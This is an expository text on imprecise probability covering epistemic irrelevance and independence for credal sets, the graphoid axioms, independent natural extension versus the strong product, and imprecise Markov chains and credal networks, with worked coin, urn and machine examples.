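The irrelevance depends on the first and last rows of the table. Suppose the person knew that one coin had a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, but not which was which. Only the two middle rows would remain, and heads would have a probability of exactly 0.5 before the person learned which coin it was. Afterwards the probability could be 0.4 or 0.6, so $X$ would be relevant to $Y$. A person who leaves open that the coins differ can therefore judge $X$ irrelevant only if they also leave open that the coins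 are alike.

With a single distribution $p$, irrelevance in one direction implies irrelevance in the other. If $p(y\mid x)=p(y)$, then

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=p(x).$$

This argument does not apply to the credal set, because the premise is false for some members. In the second row, heads has probability 0.5 overall but 0.4 with coin A.

The argument also divides by $p(y)$, so it can fail when events have probability zero. For example, a doctor might give a certain mutation probability zero but still have views about how patients with it would recover. Learning about a patient's recovery won't change the probability of the mutation, so recovery is irrelevant to the mutation. But the mutation is relevant to recovery, because learning that a patient has it would change the doctor's expectations about their recovery.

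The computer scientist Judea Pearl described another asymmetry, which involves vacuous beliefs. If a person has vacuous beliefs about whether a patient is ill, belief inertia keeps those beliefs vacuous after an accurate but imperfect test, whatever the result. The test result is therefore epistemically irrelevant to the illness, even though the illness is highly relevant to the result. The bent coins show that asymmetry can also arise without vacuous beliefs, because every combination of coin and result has a lower probability of 0.2. According to Cozman and Walley, Pearl seems to have thought that asymmetry arises only in cases like the medical test.

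Pearl's case also shows that the word "irrelevant" can mislead. The test is not worthless, since a positive result is strong evidence of illness under nearly every distribution in the vacuous set.

### Epistemic, strong and complete independence

Two variables are epistemically independent if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other. This is symmetric by definition, but it still allows individual distributions to make the variables correlated. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* gives an example with two coins, each of which lands heads with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. A person judges only that these limits would remain the same for each coin after they saw the other. Their credal set then includes this distribution:

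| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| First coin tails | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Here each coin lands heads with probability 1/2, which falls to 1/4 if the other coin lands heads and rises to 3/4 if the other lands tails. All three probabilities are within the limits, so the distribution is compatible with epistemic independence even though the coins are correlated. De Bock explains that the judgement makes a person's beliefs about the two variables independent, but does not express a belief that the variables themselves are independent.

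Complete independence, the most direct alternative, requires every distribution in the joint credal set to satisfy the ordinary condition $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y)$. Strong independence requires this only of the extreme points. Both rule out the distribution in the table, where the coins land on different sides with probability 3/4. For two independent coins within the same limits, that probability is at most 5/8, and averaging such distributions cannot raise it above 5/8.

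Strong independence implies epistemic independence if the relevant lower probabilities are positive. A gamble on $Y$ has its lowest expectation at an extreme point of the joint credal set, both before and after we condition on $X$. Since $X$ and $Y$ are independent at every extreme point, conditioning doesn't change the gamble's expectation at any of these points, so its lowest expectation also stays the same.

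Levi's confirmational irrelevance compares credal sets directly instead of comparing their lower expectations. It requires that learning $X$ leave the set of distributions for $Y$ unchanged. For closed convex sets this is equivalent to epistemic irrelevance, but for other sets it can be stricter. Suppose each of the two bent coins has a probability of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6. Before the person learns which coin it is, the candidate probabilities for heads are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 arises if the two coins differ. Learning which coin it is removes 0.5 from the set but doesn't change the lower and upper expectations, so $X$ is epistemically irrelevant to $Y$ but not confirmationally irrelevant.

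The last column of the following table applies each notion to the original example, where $a$ and $b$ can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Notion | What it requires | Bent coins |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic irrelevance of $X$ to $Y$ | Learning $X$ leaves the lower and upper expectations about $Y$ unchanged | Holds |
| Confirmational irrelevance of $X$ to $Y$ | Learning $X$ leaves the set of distributions for $Y$ unchanged | Holds |
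| Epistemic independence | $X$ and $Y$ are epistemically irrelevant to each other | Fails |
| Strong independence | Every extreme point makes $X$ and $Y$ independent | Fails |
| Complete independence | Every distribution makes $X$ and $Y$ independent | Fails |

### Averaging destroys independence

Strong and complete independence differ because an average of two distributions can make variables dependent even if neither of the originals does. Suppose a machine makes two coins that both have a 1/3 chance of heads or both have a 2/3 chance. In either case the tosses are independent, so the probability of two heads is 1/9 or 4/9. Averaging the two distributions gives

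$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac19+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49=\tfrac{5}{18}.$$

The average gives each coin a probability of 1/2, so independence would require 1/4, slightly less than 5/18. The dependence arises because someone who thinks the two cases equally likely will treat a head on the first coin as evidence for the higher chance, and will therefore raise their probability of a head on the second from 1/2 to 5/9.

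More generally, suppose one distribution gives the two coins independent probabilities $p_1$ and $q_1$ of landing heads, and another gives them $p_2$ and $q_2$. If we average these distributions with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the probability of two heads differs from the product of the separate averages by

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(p_1-p_2)(q_1-q_2).$$

This is zero only if one of the weights is zero or the two distributions have the same marginal for at least one coin. A convex credal set can therefore satisfy complete independence only if it is precise about at least one variable.

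This is awkward for Levi's argument that a credal set should include averages because each is a possible way to resolve a conflict. Two advisers may disagree about the coins' chances but agree that the tosses are independent, and every average of this kind would contradict that shared judgment. As with Bradley's biased coin, there is a case for leaving the averages out, but doing so does not change any prices.

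*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* notes that lower expectations alone can therefore express epistemic irrelevance but not complete independence. It mentions recent work that might express complete independence through a person's choices among several options. It also argues for complete independence over strong independence, because only complete independence can be clearly interpreted as uncertainty about which distribution is correct. The choice makes little practical difference, because both give the same bounds for most quantities that people calculate.

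### Single values and events

The definition of epistemic irrelevance covers only the case where a person learns the exact value of $X$. They might instead learn something less specific, such as that $X$ is even. De Bock calls the version of epistemic independence that covers only exact values atom-independence, and the one that covers every event event-independence.

If $X$ has finitely many values and the event that $X$ lies in some group $B$ has positive lower probability, then irrelevance of the exact values implies irrelevance of that event. The lower expectation of a gamble given $B$ is at least the lowest of its lower expectations given the single values in $B$. Those all equal the original lower expectation, so the one given $B$ cannot be below it. If it were higher, the person would have had reason to pay more for the gamble in the first place, because $B$ had positive lower probability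 and the price would be no lower if $B$ did not happen.

When a lower probability is zero, partial information can be relevant even when full information is not. Cozman and Walley describe two urns, one with two red balls and one blue, the other with one red ball and two blue. Someone tosses a fair coin, chooses an urn by an unknown rule, and draws a ball from it. The rule may choose the same urn whatever the toss, or a different urn for heads and tails. An observer whose beliefs about the rule are vacuous gives red a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

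If the observer learns only that the rule chooses different urns for heads and tails, the probability of red becomes exactly 1/2, because the coin toss then selects an urn at random. If they also learn how the coin landed, the probability returns to its original range, because the ball could still have come from either urn.

The two versions of independence can lead to different conclusions when there are infinitely many values. De Bock's example has two unknown positive whole numbers. Each is odd with probability 1/2, but every particular number has probability zero. The probability that the first number is odd and the second is even is 1/4 under event-independence, but the lower probability is 0 under atom-independence. This is because a person's beliefs after learning a number of probability zero place no constraint on what they believe now, so they might think that the two numbers are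 always both odd or both even.

Atom-independence is the usual definition because Walley used it in his theory, which conditions mainly on the possible outcomes of an experiment. De Bock recommends replacing it with event-independence. The example is a good reason to do so, since someone who calls two numbers independent surely does not mean to allow that they always match in this way.

### The graphoid axioms

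Researchers often use formal rules, called the graphoid axioms, to derive new judgements of independence from old ones without calculation. Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid both argued that such rules describe irrelevance in general. In the table below, $X\perp Y$ means that $X$ is irrelevant to $Y$. Every judgement may also be conditional on a further variable, which the table leaves out.

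Because epistemic irrelevance has a direction, Cozman and Walley check each rule in both directions. The column "Learning $X$" shows the results for the rules as written, and "Learning about $X$" shows the results with every judgement reversed, so that $X\perp Y$ becomes $Y\perp X$. "Holds" means the rule is valid if the values a person might learn have positive lower probability, and "fails" means there is a counterexample.

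| Rule | Learning $X$ | Learning about $X$ | Epistemic independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: if $X\perp Y$, then $Y\perp X$ | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Redundancy: $X\perp Y$ given $X$ | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Decomposition: if $X\perp(W,Y)$, then $X\perp Y$ | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Weak union: if $X\perp(W,Y)$, then $X\perp W$ given $Y$ | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Contraction: if $X\perp Y$, and $X\perp W$ given $Y$, then $X\perp(W,Y)$ | Fails | Holds | Fails |
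| Intersection: if $X\perp W$ given $Y$, and $X\perp Y$ given $W$, then $X\perp(W,Y)$ | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Contraction fails in a variation on the two urns. Suppose a second fair coin determines whether the rule chooses the same urn for heads and tails or different ones. Let $X$ be this choice, $Y$ the first coin toss and $W$ the colour of the ball. $X$ is irrelevant to $Y$. It is also irrelevant to $W$ once the observer knows $Y$, because the probability of red is then between 1/3 and 2/3 whatever $X$ is. But if the observer doesn't know $Y$, $X$ is relevant to $W$. The probability of red is between 5/12 and 7/12 before the observer learns $X$. It becomes exactly 1/2 if the rule chooses different urns, and between 1/3 and 2/3 if it chooses the same one. All eight combinations of the three variables have positive lower probability, whereas the counterexample for epistemic independence,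 which is the original version with a vacuous observer, involves lower probabilities of zero.

Intersection fails for three tosses of a fair coin that may be connected in any way. Each toss on its own has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. After seeing one toss, a person becomes vacuous about the others, since the first might determine them, and seeing a second toss leaves them vacuous about the third. The second toss is therefore irrelevant to the third given the first, and the first is irrelevant to the third given the second. Intersection would imply that the two together are irrelevant to the third, but seeing them changes its probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1. Cozman and Walley also limit the connection so that each result always has a probability of at least 1/3 given the other two tosses. Intersection still fails, because the probability goes from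 1/2 to a range between 1/3 and 2/3.

### Should they count as axioms?

Someone who regards the graphoid rules as essential to irrelevance could conclude that epistemic irrelevance is not a kind of irrelevance. Cozman and Walley reply that the usual defence of the rules does not support the ones that fail. Pearl justified contraction by saying that if $W$ is irrelevant to $X$ after we learn irrelevant information $Y$, it must have been irrelevant before. His argument concerns learning about $X$, and the rule holds in that direction. The argument extends to learning the value of $X$ only if we also assume symmetry, which in ordinary language is part of independence but not of irrelevance. Dawid himself, quoted in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, doubted that irrelevance has to be symmetric.

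*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* explains why contraction fails. The rule depends on the assumption that beliefs about $Y$, together with beliefs about $W$ given $Y$, determine all beliefs about the pair. This is true for a single distribution, because multiplying the probabilities gives the joint distribution, but it is generally not true for credal sets. In the urn example, the observer's beliefs about the toss, and about the colour given the toss, are the same whatever the second coin shows, but their beliefs about the pair are different. Cozman and Walley prove that contraction holds if the distributions for $W$ given $Y$ are precise.

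These replies are a convincing defence of the concept, but losing contraction still causes practical problems. A person who has judged $X$ irrelevant to one variable, and irrelevant to another given the first, cannot conclude that it is irrelevant to the two together and must judge that separately. The graphoid rules also help people read independence from a graph, so networks based on epistemic irrelevance need other proofs.

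### Choosing a notion

Strong and complete independence are suitable when one distribution is correct but unknown. If two coins have fixed chances and nothing connects their tosses, the correct distribution makes the tosses independent, so every candidate distribution should too. De Cooman and colleagues list common reasons why the numbers in such a model might remain unknown: finding them may take too much time or money, experts may disagree about them, or data may be missing in a way that depends on the missing values.

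When the credal set instead represents an expert's beliefs, and those beliefs are themselves imprecise, de Cooman and colleagues argue that epistemic irrelevance is the better choice because it refers only to the expert's lower and upper expectations. It is also the weaker assumption, so it avoids the overconfident conclusions that strong independence could produce when strong independence is unjustified. They accept that strong independence may sometimes be right, or a good approximation, for an expert's beliefs.

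Epistemic irrelevance can also be useful when there is a correct distribution. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* points out that people often assume independence only because it makes the mathematics easier, and suggests irrelevance as a way to allow for mild correlation. Wider intervals allow stronger correlation. With limits of 1/4 and 3/4, irrelevance allowed two coins to land on different sides three times out of four. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, it would allow this three times out of five.

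Evidence may support limits on a probability without supporting independence. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that between 1% and 3% of its parts will fail at any working temperature, and an engineer knows nothing else about the effect of temperature. She can judge temperature irrelevant to failure, because the same limits apply at every temperature. Strong independence would require each extreme point to give the same failure rate at every temperature, and she has no grounds for thinking that the rate is constant. Nor should she assume that failure is irrelevant to temperature, since hot parts may fail three times as often as cold ones.

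## Building joint models from judgements of irrelevance

An engineer who judges temperature irrelevant to failure has one set of beliefs about temperature and another about failure. Some quantities, such as the cost of repairs, depend on both. Suppose she thinks a part will run hot with probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and will fail with probability between 0.01 and 0.03 at either temperature. A failure costs 300 if the part is hot and 100 if it is cold.

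If the part is hot, the expected cost is between 3 and 9, and if it is cold, between 1 and 3. The overall expected cost is lowest when both of these expectations and the probability that the part is hot take their lowest values, which gives $0.2\times 3+0.8\times 1=1.4$. It is highest when all three take their highest values, which gives $0.4\times 9+0.6\times 3=5.4$.

### Irrelevance in one direction

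The same method works for any gamble $f$ on two variables $X$ and $Y$ when $X$ is irrelevant to $Y$. Under a distribution $p$, the expectation of $f$ is

$$E_p(f)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,f(x,y).$$

The beliefs about $Y$ and the judgement of irrelevance require the distribution of $Y$ given each $x$ to belong to the credal set for $Y$. They do not require it to be the same distribution for every $x$. We can therefore minimise the inner sum separately for each $x$, and then minimise over the distributions for $X$:

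$$\underline{E}(f)=\underline{E}_X(g),\qquad\text{where } g(x)=\underline{E}_Y\big(f(x,Y)\big).$$

This is the irrelevant natural extension, the least committal joint model with these beliefs about $X$ and $Y$ in which $X$ is irrelevant to $Y$. It leaves the original beliefs about $Y$ unchanged, because the overall distribution of $Y$ is an average of the conditional ones and so stays inside the convex credal set. De Cooman and colleagues note that for a single distribution, the formula is the law of iterated expectations.

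Prices lead to the same formula. For each $x$, the person would buy $f$ at any price below $g(x)$ in a deal that is called off unless $X=x$. Together, these deals amount to giving up $g(X)$ in exchange for $f$. The person should therefore be willing to pay at least as much for $f$ as for $g(X)$, and the highest price they would pay for $g(X)$ is $\underline{E}_X(g)$.

If the person knows nothing about $X$, the outer step takes the smallest value of $g$. De Cooman and Miranda describe this case with desirable gambles. The model contains every gamble that, for each value of $X$, reduces to either a desirable gamble on $Y$ or zero, and is desirable for at least one value.

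The order of the two steps matters. Suppose two coins each land heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet on the first coin landing heads costs 0.4 but is called off unless the second coin lands heads. The net payoff is 0.6 for two heads, −0.4 for tails then heads, and 0 otherwise. If only the first coin is irrelevant to the second, the lower expectation is 0.24 after the first coin lands heads and −0.24 after it lands tails, so the overall lower expectation is $0.4\times 0.24-0.6\times 0.24=-0.048$. If only the second coin is irrelevant to the first, the lower expectation is 0 however the second coin lands, so the overall lower expectation is also 0.

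### Irrelevance in both directions

The independent natural extension is the least committal joint model with given beliefs about $X$ and $Y$ that makes the two epistemically independent. Walley defined it for two variables, and de Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Independent Natural Extension*, generalised it to any finite number. If $\mathcal{M}_X$ and $\mathcal{M}_Y$ are the separate credal sets, the joint credal set contains every distribution $p$ such that

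$$p(\cdot\mid x)\in\mathcal{M}_Y \text{ if } p(x)>0,\qquad p(\cdot\mid y)\in\mathcal{M}_X \text{ if } p(y)>0,$$

for all values $x$ and $y$.

For the two coins, this means that each coin must have a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 after either result of the other. Changing the result of one coin can therefore make a pair of results at most 1.5 times as likely. Heads then tails, for example, can be at most 1.5 times as likely as two heads. The distributions that meet this condition form a convex set with six extreme points:

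| Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails | Coins land alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the top four rows, the coins are independent in the ordinary sense, each with a 0.4 or 0.6 probability of heads, while in the bottom two they are correlated. These six rows are enough to find the bounds for any gamble on the two coins. The next table compares the bounds under different judgements.

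| Judgement | Coins land alike | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| First coin irrelevant to second | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Strong independence | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

Without a judgement about how the coins are related, both could be fair and always land alike, or always land differently. Strong independence leaves only the top four rows of the previous table and their averages.

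The judgement that the second coin is irrelevant to the first adds nothing for these two events, but it can make a large difference elsewhere. Suppose the person knows the first coin is fair. If they judge only that the first coin is irrelevant to the second, the probability that the coins land alike can still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If they also judge the second irrelevant to the first, the first coin must have a probability of exactly 1/2 after either result of the second. This is ordinary independence, so the coins land alike with probability 1/2. More generally, if beliefs about one of the variables are precise, epistemic and strong independence give the same joint model.

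### Prices and desirable gambles

The bound of 0.4 for landing alike also follows from two bets. The person would pay up to 0.4 for a bet that the second coin lands heads, called off unless the first lands heads, and the same for a bet that the second lands tails, called off unless the first lands tails. Exactly one of these bets goes ahead, so together they cost 0.4 and pay 1 if the coins land alike. The distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 shows that the judgements support no higher price.

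The general formula looks for the best combination of such deals:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sup_{h,k}\ \min_{x,y}\Big[f(x,y)-\big(h(x,y)-\underline{E}_Y(h(x,Y))\big)-\big(k(x,y)-\underline{E}_X(k(X,y))\big)\Big].$$

For each value of $X$, the gamble $h$ becomes a gamble on $Y$, which the person buys at their usual price for it. The same is true of $k$ with the variables swapped. For the coins, we can let $h$ be the bet that they land the same way and let $k$ be zero. The expression in square brackets is then 0.4 for every pair of results.

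The independent natural extension, expressed as a set of desirable gambles, consists of all sums of two kinds of gamble. The first kind reduces to a desirable gamble on $Y$, or to zero, when the value of $X$ is fixed, and the second is defined the same way with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. De Cooman and Miranda prove that the resulting cone is coherent, that it agrees with the original model for each variable, and that every other model satisfying the judgements contains it.

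With three or more variables, someone could judge that any group of them is irrelevant to any other group, or only that any group is irrelevant to each single variable outside it. The second judgement is weaker, but de Cooman and colleagues show that both have the same least committal model. This result is helpful because the contraction rule fails for epistemic independence, so the stronger judgement cannot simply be derived from the weaker one.

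### Four properties

The independent natural extension has four properties that make it easier to use.

**External additivity.** The lower expectation of a sum of gambles on separate variables is the sum of their lower expectations:

$$\underline{E}\big(f(X)+h(Y)\big)=\underline{E}_X(f)+\underline{E}_Y(h).$$

The expected number of heads is therefore between 0.8 and 1.2. Unlike bets on heads and tails for the same coin, bets on different coins do not hedge each other. External additivity holds even if the person makes no judgement about how the coins are related, because the expectation of the sum depends only on each coin's own distribution.

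The lower expectations of bets on separate variables can fail to add up if the person believes more than that the variables are irrelevant to each other. Suppose they know that two coins have the same probability of heads, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and that neither toss affects the other. A bet that pays 1 if the first coin lands heads and a bet that pays 1 if the second lands tails each have a lower expectation of 0.4, but their combined expectation is exactly 1. The coins are still epistemically independent, because seeing how one lands leaves the bounds for the other at 0.4 and 0.6. This joint model is one of many that satisfy the judgement of independence, and it is more committal than the independent natural extension.

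**Factorisation.** If $g$ is never negative, then

$$\underline{E}\big(g(X)\,h(Y)\big)=\begin{cases}\underline{E}_X(g)\,\underline{E}_Y(h) & \text{if } \underline{E}_Y(h)\ge 0,\\[2pt] \overline{E}_X(g)\,\underline{E}_Y(h) & \text{if } \underline{E}_Y(h)\le 0.\end{cases}$$

We can think of $g(X)$ as the stake in a bet on $Y$. The worst stake is small if the bet is favourable even in the worst case, and large if the bet can be unfavourable. For example, a bet that wins 1 if the second coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails has a lower expectation of −0.2. If the bet only happens when the first coin lands heads, its lower expectation is $0.6\times(-0.2)=-0.12$.

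For events, factorisation means that lower probabilities multiply, and so do upper ones. The lower and upper probabilities of two heads are therefore 0.16 and 0.36. Similarly, if the main pump fails with a probability between 0.03 and 0.07, and its backup with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, then both fail with a probability between 0.0024 and 0.0084. Without any judgement about how the failures are related, the upper limit would be 0.07.

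**Marginalisation.** If we build a joint model for three coins and then ignore the third, we get the joint model for the other two. Adding variables therefore never changes the answers to questions about the original ones.

Combining the models for two coins and then adding the third gives the same result as combining all three at once. This property is called associativity, and it means we can build a large model in stages.

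### The strong product

The strong product is the least committal joint model that makes the variables strongly independent. We get it by multiplying each distribution for $X$ by each distribution for $Y$ and taking all averages of the results:

$$\underline{S}(f)=\min\{E_{p\times q}(f) : p\in\mathcal{M}_X,\ q\in\mathcal{M}_Y\}.$$

The strong product is never less precise than the independent natural extension. Each product of marginal distributions makes the variables independent in the ordinary sense, so it belongs to the independent natural extension's set of joint distributions. That set is convex, so it also contains the averages of these products. The strong product therefore minimises over a subset of the distributions used by the independent natural extension, so its lower expectations cannot be lower.

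The strong product can be strictly more precise than the independent natural extension even when the limits on the variables' probabilities are not symmetrical. De Cooman and Miranda adapt an example from Walley in which each of two variables is 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The lower probability that they are equal is 1/2 under the strong product but only 5/11 under the independent natural extension. Of the two models, only the strong product would therefore justify paying 0.49 for a bet that returns 1 if the variables are equal.

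For many other gambles, the two models agree. De Bock proves that, if $g$ is never negative,

$$\underline{E}\big(f(X)+g(X)\,h(Y)\big)=\underline{E}_X\big(f+g\,\underline{E}_Y(h)\big).$$

External additivity and factorisation are both special cases. The strong product gives the same value, because the product of a worst distribution for $h$ and a worst distribution for the right-hand side attains it. Every gamble on two coins has this form if we let $h$ pay 1 when the second coin lands heads and let $g$ be how much more the gamble pays for heads than for tails on that coin. The two models can therefore disagree only if the result of the first coin determines whether heads on the second raises or lowers the payoff. This happens in a bet that the coins land alike, but not in a bet on two heads or on at least one head.

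Besides the four properties above, the strong product has one named after the Russian mathematician Vladimir Kuznetsov, which lets us multiply the intervals for gambles on separate variables even if both gambles can be negative. Suppose a gamble on each coin wins 1 for heads and loses 1 for tails. Each has an expectation between −0.2 and 0.2, so multiplying the intervals gives −0.04 to 0.04. The product of the two gambles wins 1 if the coins land alike and loses 1 otherwise. Its lower and upper expectations are −0.04 and 0.04 under the strong product, but −0.2 and 0.2 under the independent natural extension.

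### Does the least committal model always exist?

With finitely many outcomes, it always does. The joint credal set is never empty, because it contains every product of a distribution for $X$ and a distribution for $Y$. These products also ensure that the limits for $Y$ do not become narrower after someone learns $X$, and the definition ensures that they do not become wider. (If a value of $X$ has lower probability zero, this is true under regular extension, which discards the distributions that gave that value no chance.)

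With infinitely many outcomes, whether an independent natural extension exists depends on the definition of coherence. De Bock reports that Miranda and Zaffalon found in 2015 that it may not exist under Walley's definition, which includes conglomerability. The example of the two people who each receive a positive whole number shows how this can happen. Conglomerability would require the observer to be sure beforehand that the second number is larger and also that the first number is larger. No joint model can satisfy both requirements.

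Under Williams's definition, De Bock proves that the independent natural extension of two models always exists. It can be imprecise even when both models are precise. In an example with two precise models on the whole numbers, the extension gives the event that the second number is larger a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. De Bock describes how the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld questioned the existence result by email the day before its presentation at a conference. Seidenfeld had a case in which the order of taking expectations changed the answer, and thought this ruled out a precise joint model. Both were right, because the joint model exists but need not be precise.

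Miranda and Zaffalon had also considered Williams's definition but thought the resulting model too weak. De Bock attributes much of the weakness to atom-independence, which covers only exact values. Factorisation holds fully under event-independence. This seems better than giving up on a joint model, although the example of the whole numbers shows that some answers will still be vacuous. Standard probability theory avoids this conflict because its probabilities add up over infinitely many events, so the order in which expectations are taken makes no difference.

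### The objection from correlated coins

Two of the six extreme points in the coin example make the coins correlated. One objection is that anyone who calls two tosses independent surely means to exclude such distributions.

If the person knows that nothing connects the tosses, the objection is right. This is more than knowing that each coin's limits stay the same whatever the other coin shows, and the strong product uses the extra knowledge. But suppose someone may have put weak magnets in the coins, and the person knows only that each coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever the other shows. The coins might then land alike only 40% of the time. A person who paid 0.48, the price given by the strong product, to bet that they land alike could lose 0.08 on average.

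Leaving out a justified judgement can make the bounds much wider. If each coin's probability of heads is within $\delta$ of 1/2, the probability that the two coins land alike is within $\delta$ of 1/2 under epistemic independence and within $2\delta^2$ of 1/2 under strong independence. When $\delta = 0.01$, the first interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51 and the second from 0.4998 to 0.5002. Better knowledge of each coin narrows both intervals, but the interval under strong independence narrows much faster.

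Correlation matters less for averages over many variables. De Cooman and colleagues apply a law of large numbers to joint models that factorise in the way described above. For $N$ coins with the same limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the lower probability that the proportion of heads lies between $0.4-\varepsilon$ and $0.6+\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{4}\right).$$

With 10,000 coins and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 0.996. If the person made no judgement about how the coins were related, the lower probability would be 0, since all the coins might land the same way. Epistemic independence therefore rules out dependence that would make averages unpredictable, though it allows some correlation between individual coins.

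Later work extends these ideas from prices to choice functions. A choice function specifies which options a person would reject from a menu, which can contain more than two options. It can represent some differences between belief states that prices cannot. *Independent natural extension for choice functions* (Van Camp, Blackwell and Konek, 2023) defines epistemic independence for these models. This makes the approach more general, but the objection remains.

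## Markov chains, trees and networks under epistemic irrelevance

The joint models so far have had two or three variables. With a hundred, nobody can state beliefs about every combination of values, but people can often say which variables depend directly on which others. A graph of these judgements determines how to combine many small credal sets into one large one. The simplest graph is a chain, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it.

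### A chain with two states

Suppose a machine is either working (state 0) or under repair (state 1) each day. If it is working today, it will be under repair tomorrow with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. If it is under repair today, it will be working tomorrow with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. An engineer judges that if she knew today's state, learning about earlier days would not change these limits. Her model is an imprecise Markov chain, in which the past is epistemically irrelevant to the next state given the present state.

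Let $\mathcal{M}_x$ be the credal set for tomorrow's state if today's state is $x$. The lower transition operator turns a gamble $h$ on tomorrow's state into a gamble on today's:

$$(\underline{T}h)(x)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}_x}\sum_y p(y)\,h(y).$$

Applying the operator n times gives lower expectations n days ahead. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* derives this from the formula for irrelevance in one direction by repeatedly removing the last variable in the chain. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the chain, although the number of possible histories doubles with each day.

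For a bet that pays 1 if the machine is under repair, one application of the operator gives lower bounds of 0.1 from state 0 and 0.5 from state 1. A second application gives $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.5=0.14$ from state 0 and $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.5=0.30$ from state 1. The same calculation with a maximum instead of a minimum gives the upper bounds.

| Days ahead | Probability of repair, working today | Probability of repair, under repair today |
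|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.167 to 0.400 | 0.167 to 0.401 |

The starting state soon stops mattering, and the bounds settle at values that don't change from one day to the next. The lower bound then satisfies $l=0.1(1-l)+0.5\,l$ and the upper bound satisfies $u=0.2(1-u)+0.7\,u$, so the long-run probability that the machine is under repair lies between 1/6 and 0.4.

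A credal set is stationary if it stays the same from one step to the next. Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that at least one stationary credal set always exists, but there may be several. For example, a machine that never changed state would keep whatever distribution it started with.

### Can the probabilities change from day to day?

Škulj distinguishes three interpretations of an imprecise chain. Under the sensitivity-analysis interpretation, the transition probabilities are unknown but the same every day. Under strong independence, they may change from day to day, but not in response to earlier states. Under epistemic irrelevance, they may depend on the whole history, so a machine that has broken down twice might be more likely to break down again.

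The long-run bounds are the same in all three cases. Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance also agree about any gamble on the state on a single day, so authors often do not distinguish them for chains. The interpretations can give different answers to questions about several days. One example is the probability that the machine first breaks down on Wednesday if it is working on Monday. Another is the probability that it is in the same state on Wednesday as on Monday, if it is equally likely to be working or under repair on Monday.

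| Transition probabilities | First breaks down on Wednesday | Same state on Monday and Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.545 to 0.68 |
| May change with the day | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.545 to 0.68 |
| May depend on the history | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.50 to 0.705 |

To first break down on Wednesday, the machine must survive the first night and fail on the second. The upper bound of 0.18 combines a failure probability of 0.1 on the first night with 0.2 on the second, which is impossible if the probability is the same every night. The lower bound of 0.50 in the last column requires Tuesday's transition probabilities to depend on Monday's state, which only epistemic irrelevance allows.

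Recent papers also study whether and when a chain will reach a given state. A machine that fails each night with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, whatever its history, will run for an expected 5 to 10 days before it breaks down. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak, 2025) uses lower and upper transition operators to bound the probability that a chain with a fixed but unknown transition matrix ever reaches a target. For instance, if each day a machine fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02 and its owner sells it with probability 0.1, it fails before the sale with a probability between 1/11 and 1/6. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) studies how such probabilities relate to expected waiting times.

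### From a graph to a joint model

A credal network extends this idea to any graph whose arrows do not form a loop. Each node is a variable. Its parents are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows. Each variable has a local credal set for every combination of its parents' values. The only kind of judgement the graph adds is that a variable's other non-descendants are epistemically irrelevant to it, given its parents.

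The joint credal set is the largest one that fits these judgements. It contains every distribution $p$ such that, for each variable $X_s$,

$$p(X_s\mid \text{non-descendants})\in\mathcal{M}_{s\mid\text{parents}}.$$

Each local credal set applies for every combination of values of the non-descendants, but the conditional distribution can be a different member of the set for each combination. If the network has only two nodes and no arrow between them, each is irrelevant to the other, and the joint model is the independent natural extension.

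In *Credal Nets under Epistemic Irrelevance*, De Bock and de Cooman (2012) build the same model from bets. They take each gamble that is desirable in a local model and call it off unless the non-descendants have specified values. All positive combinations of these gambles form the joint model. They show that this model is coherent, reproduces the local models, satisfies the judgements in the graph, and is the smallest model that does so.

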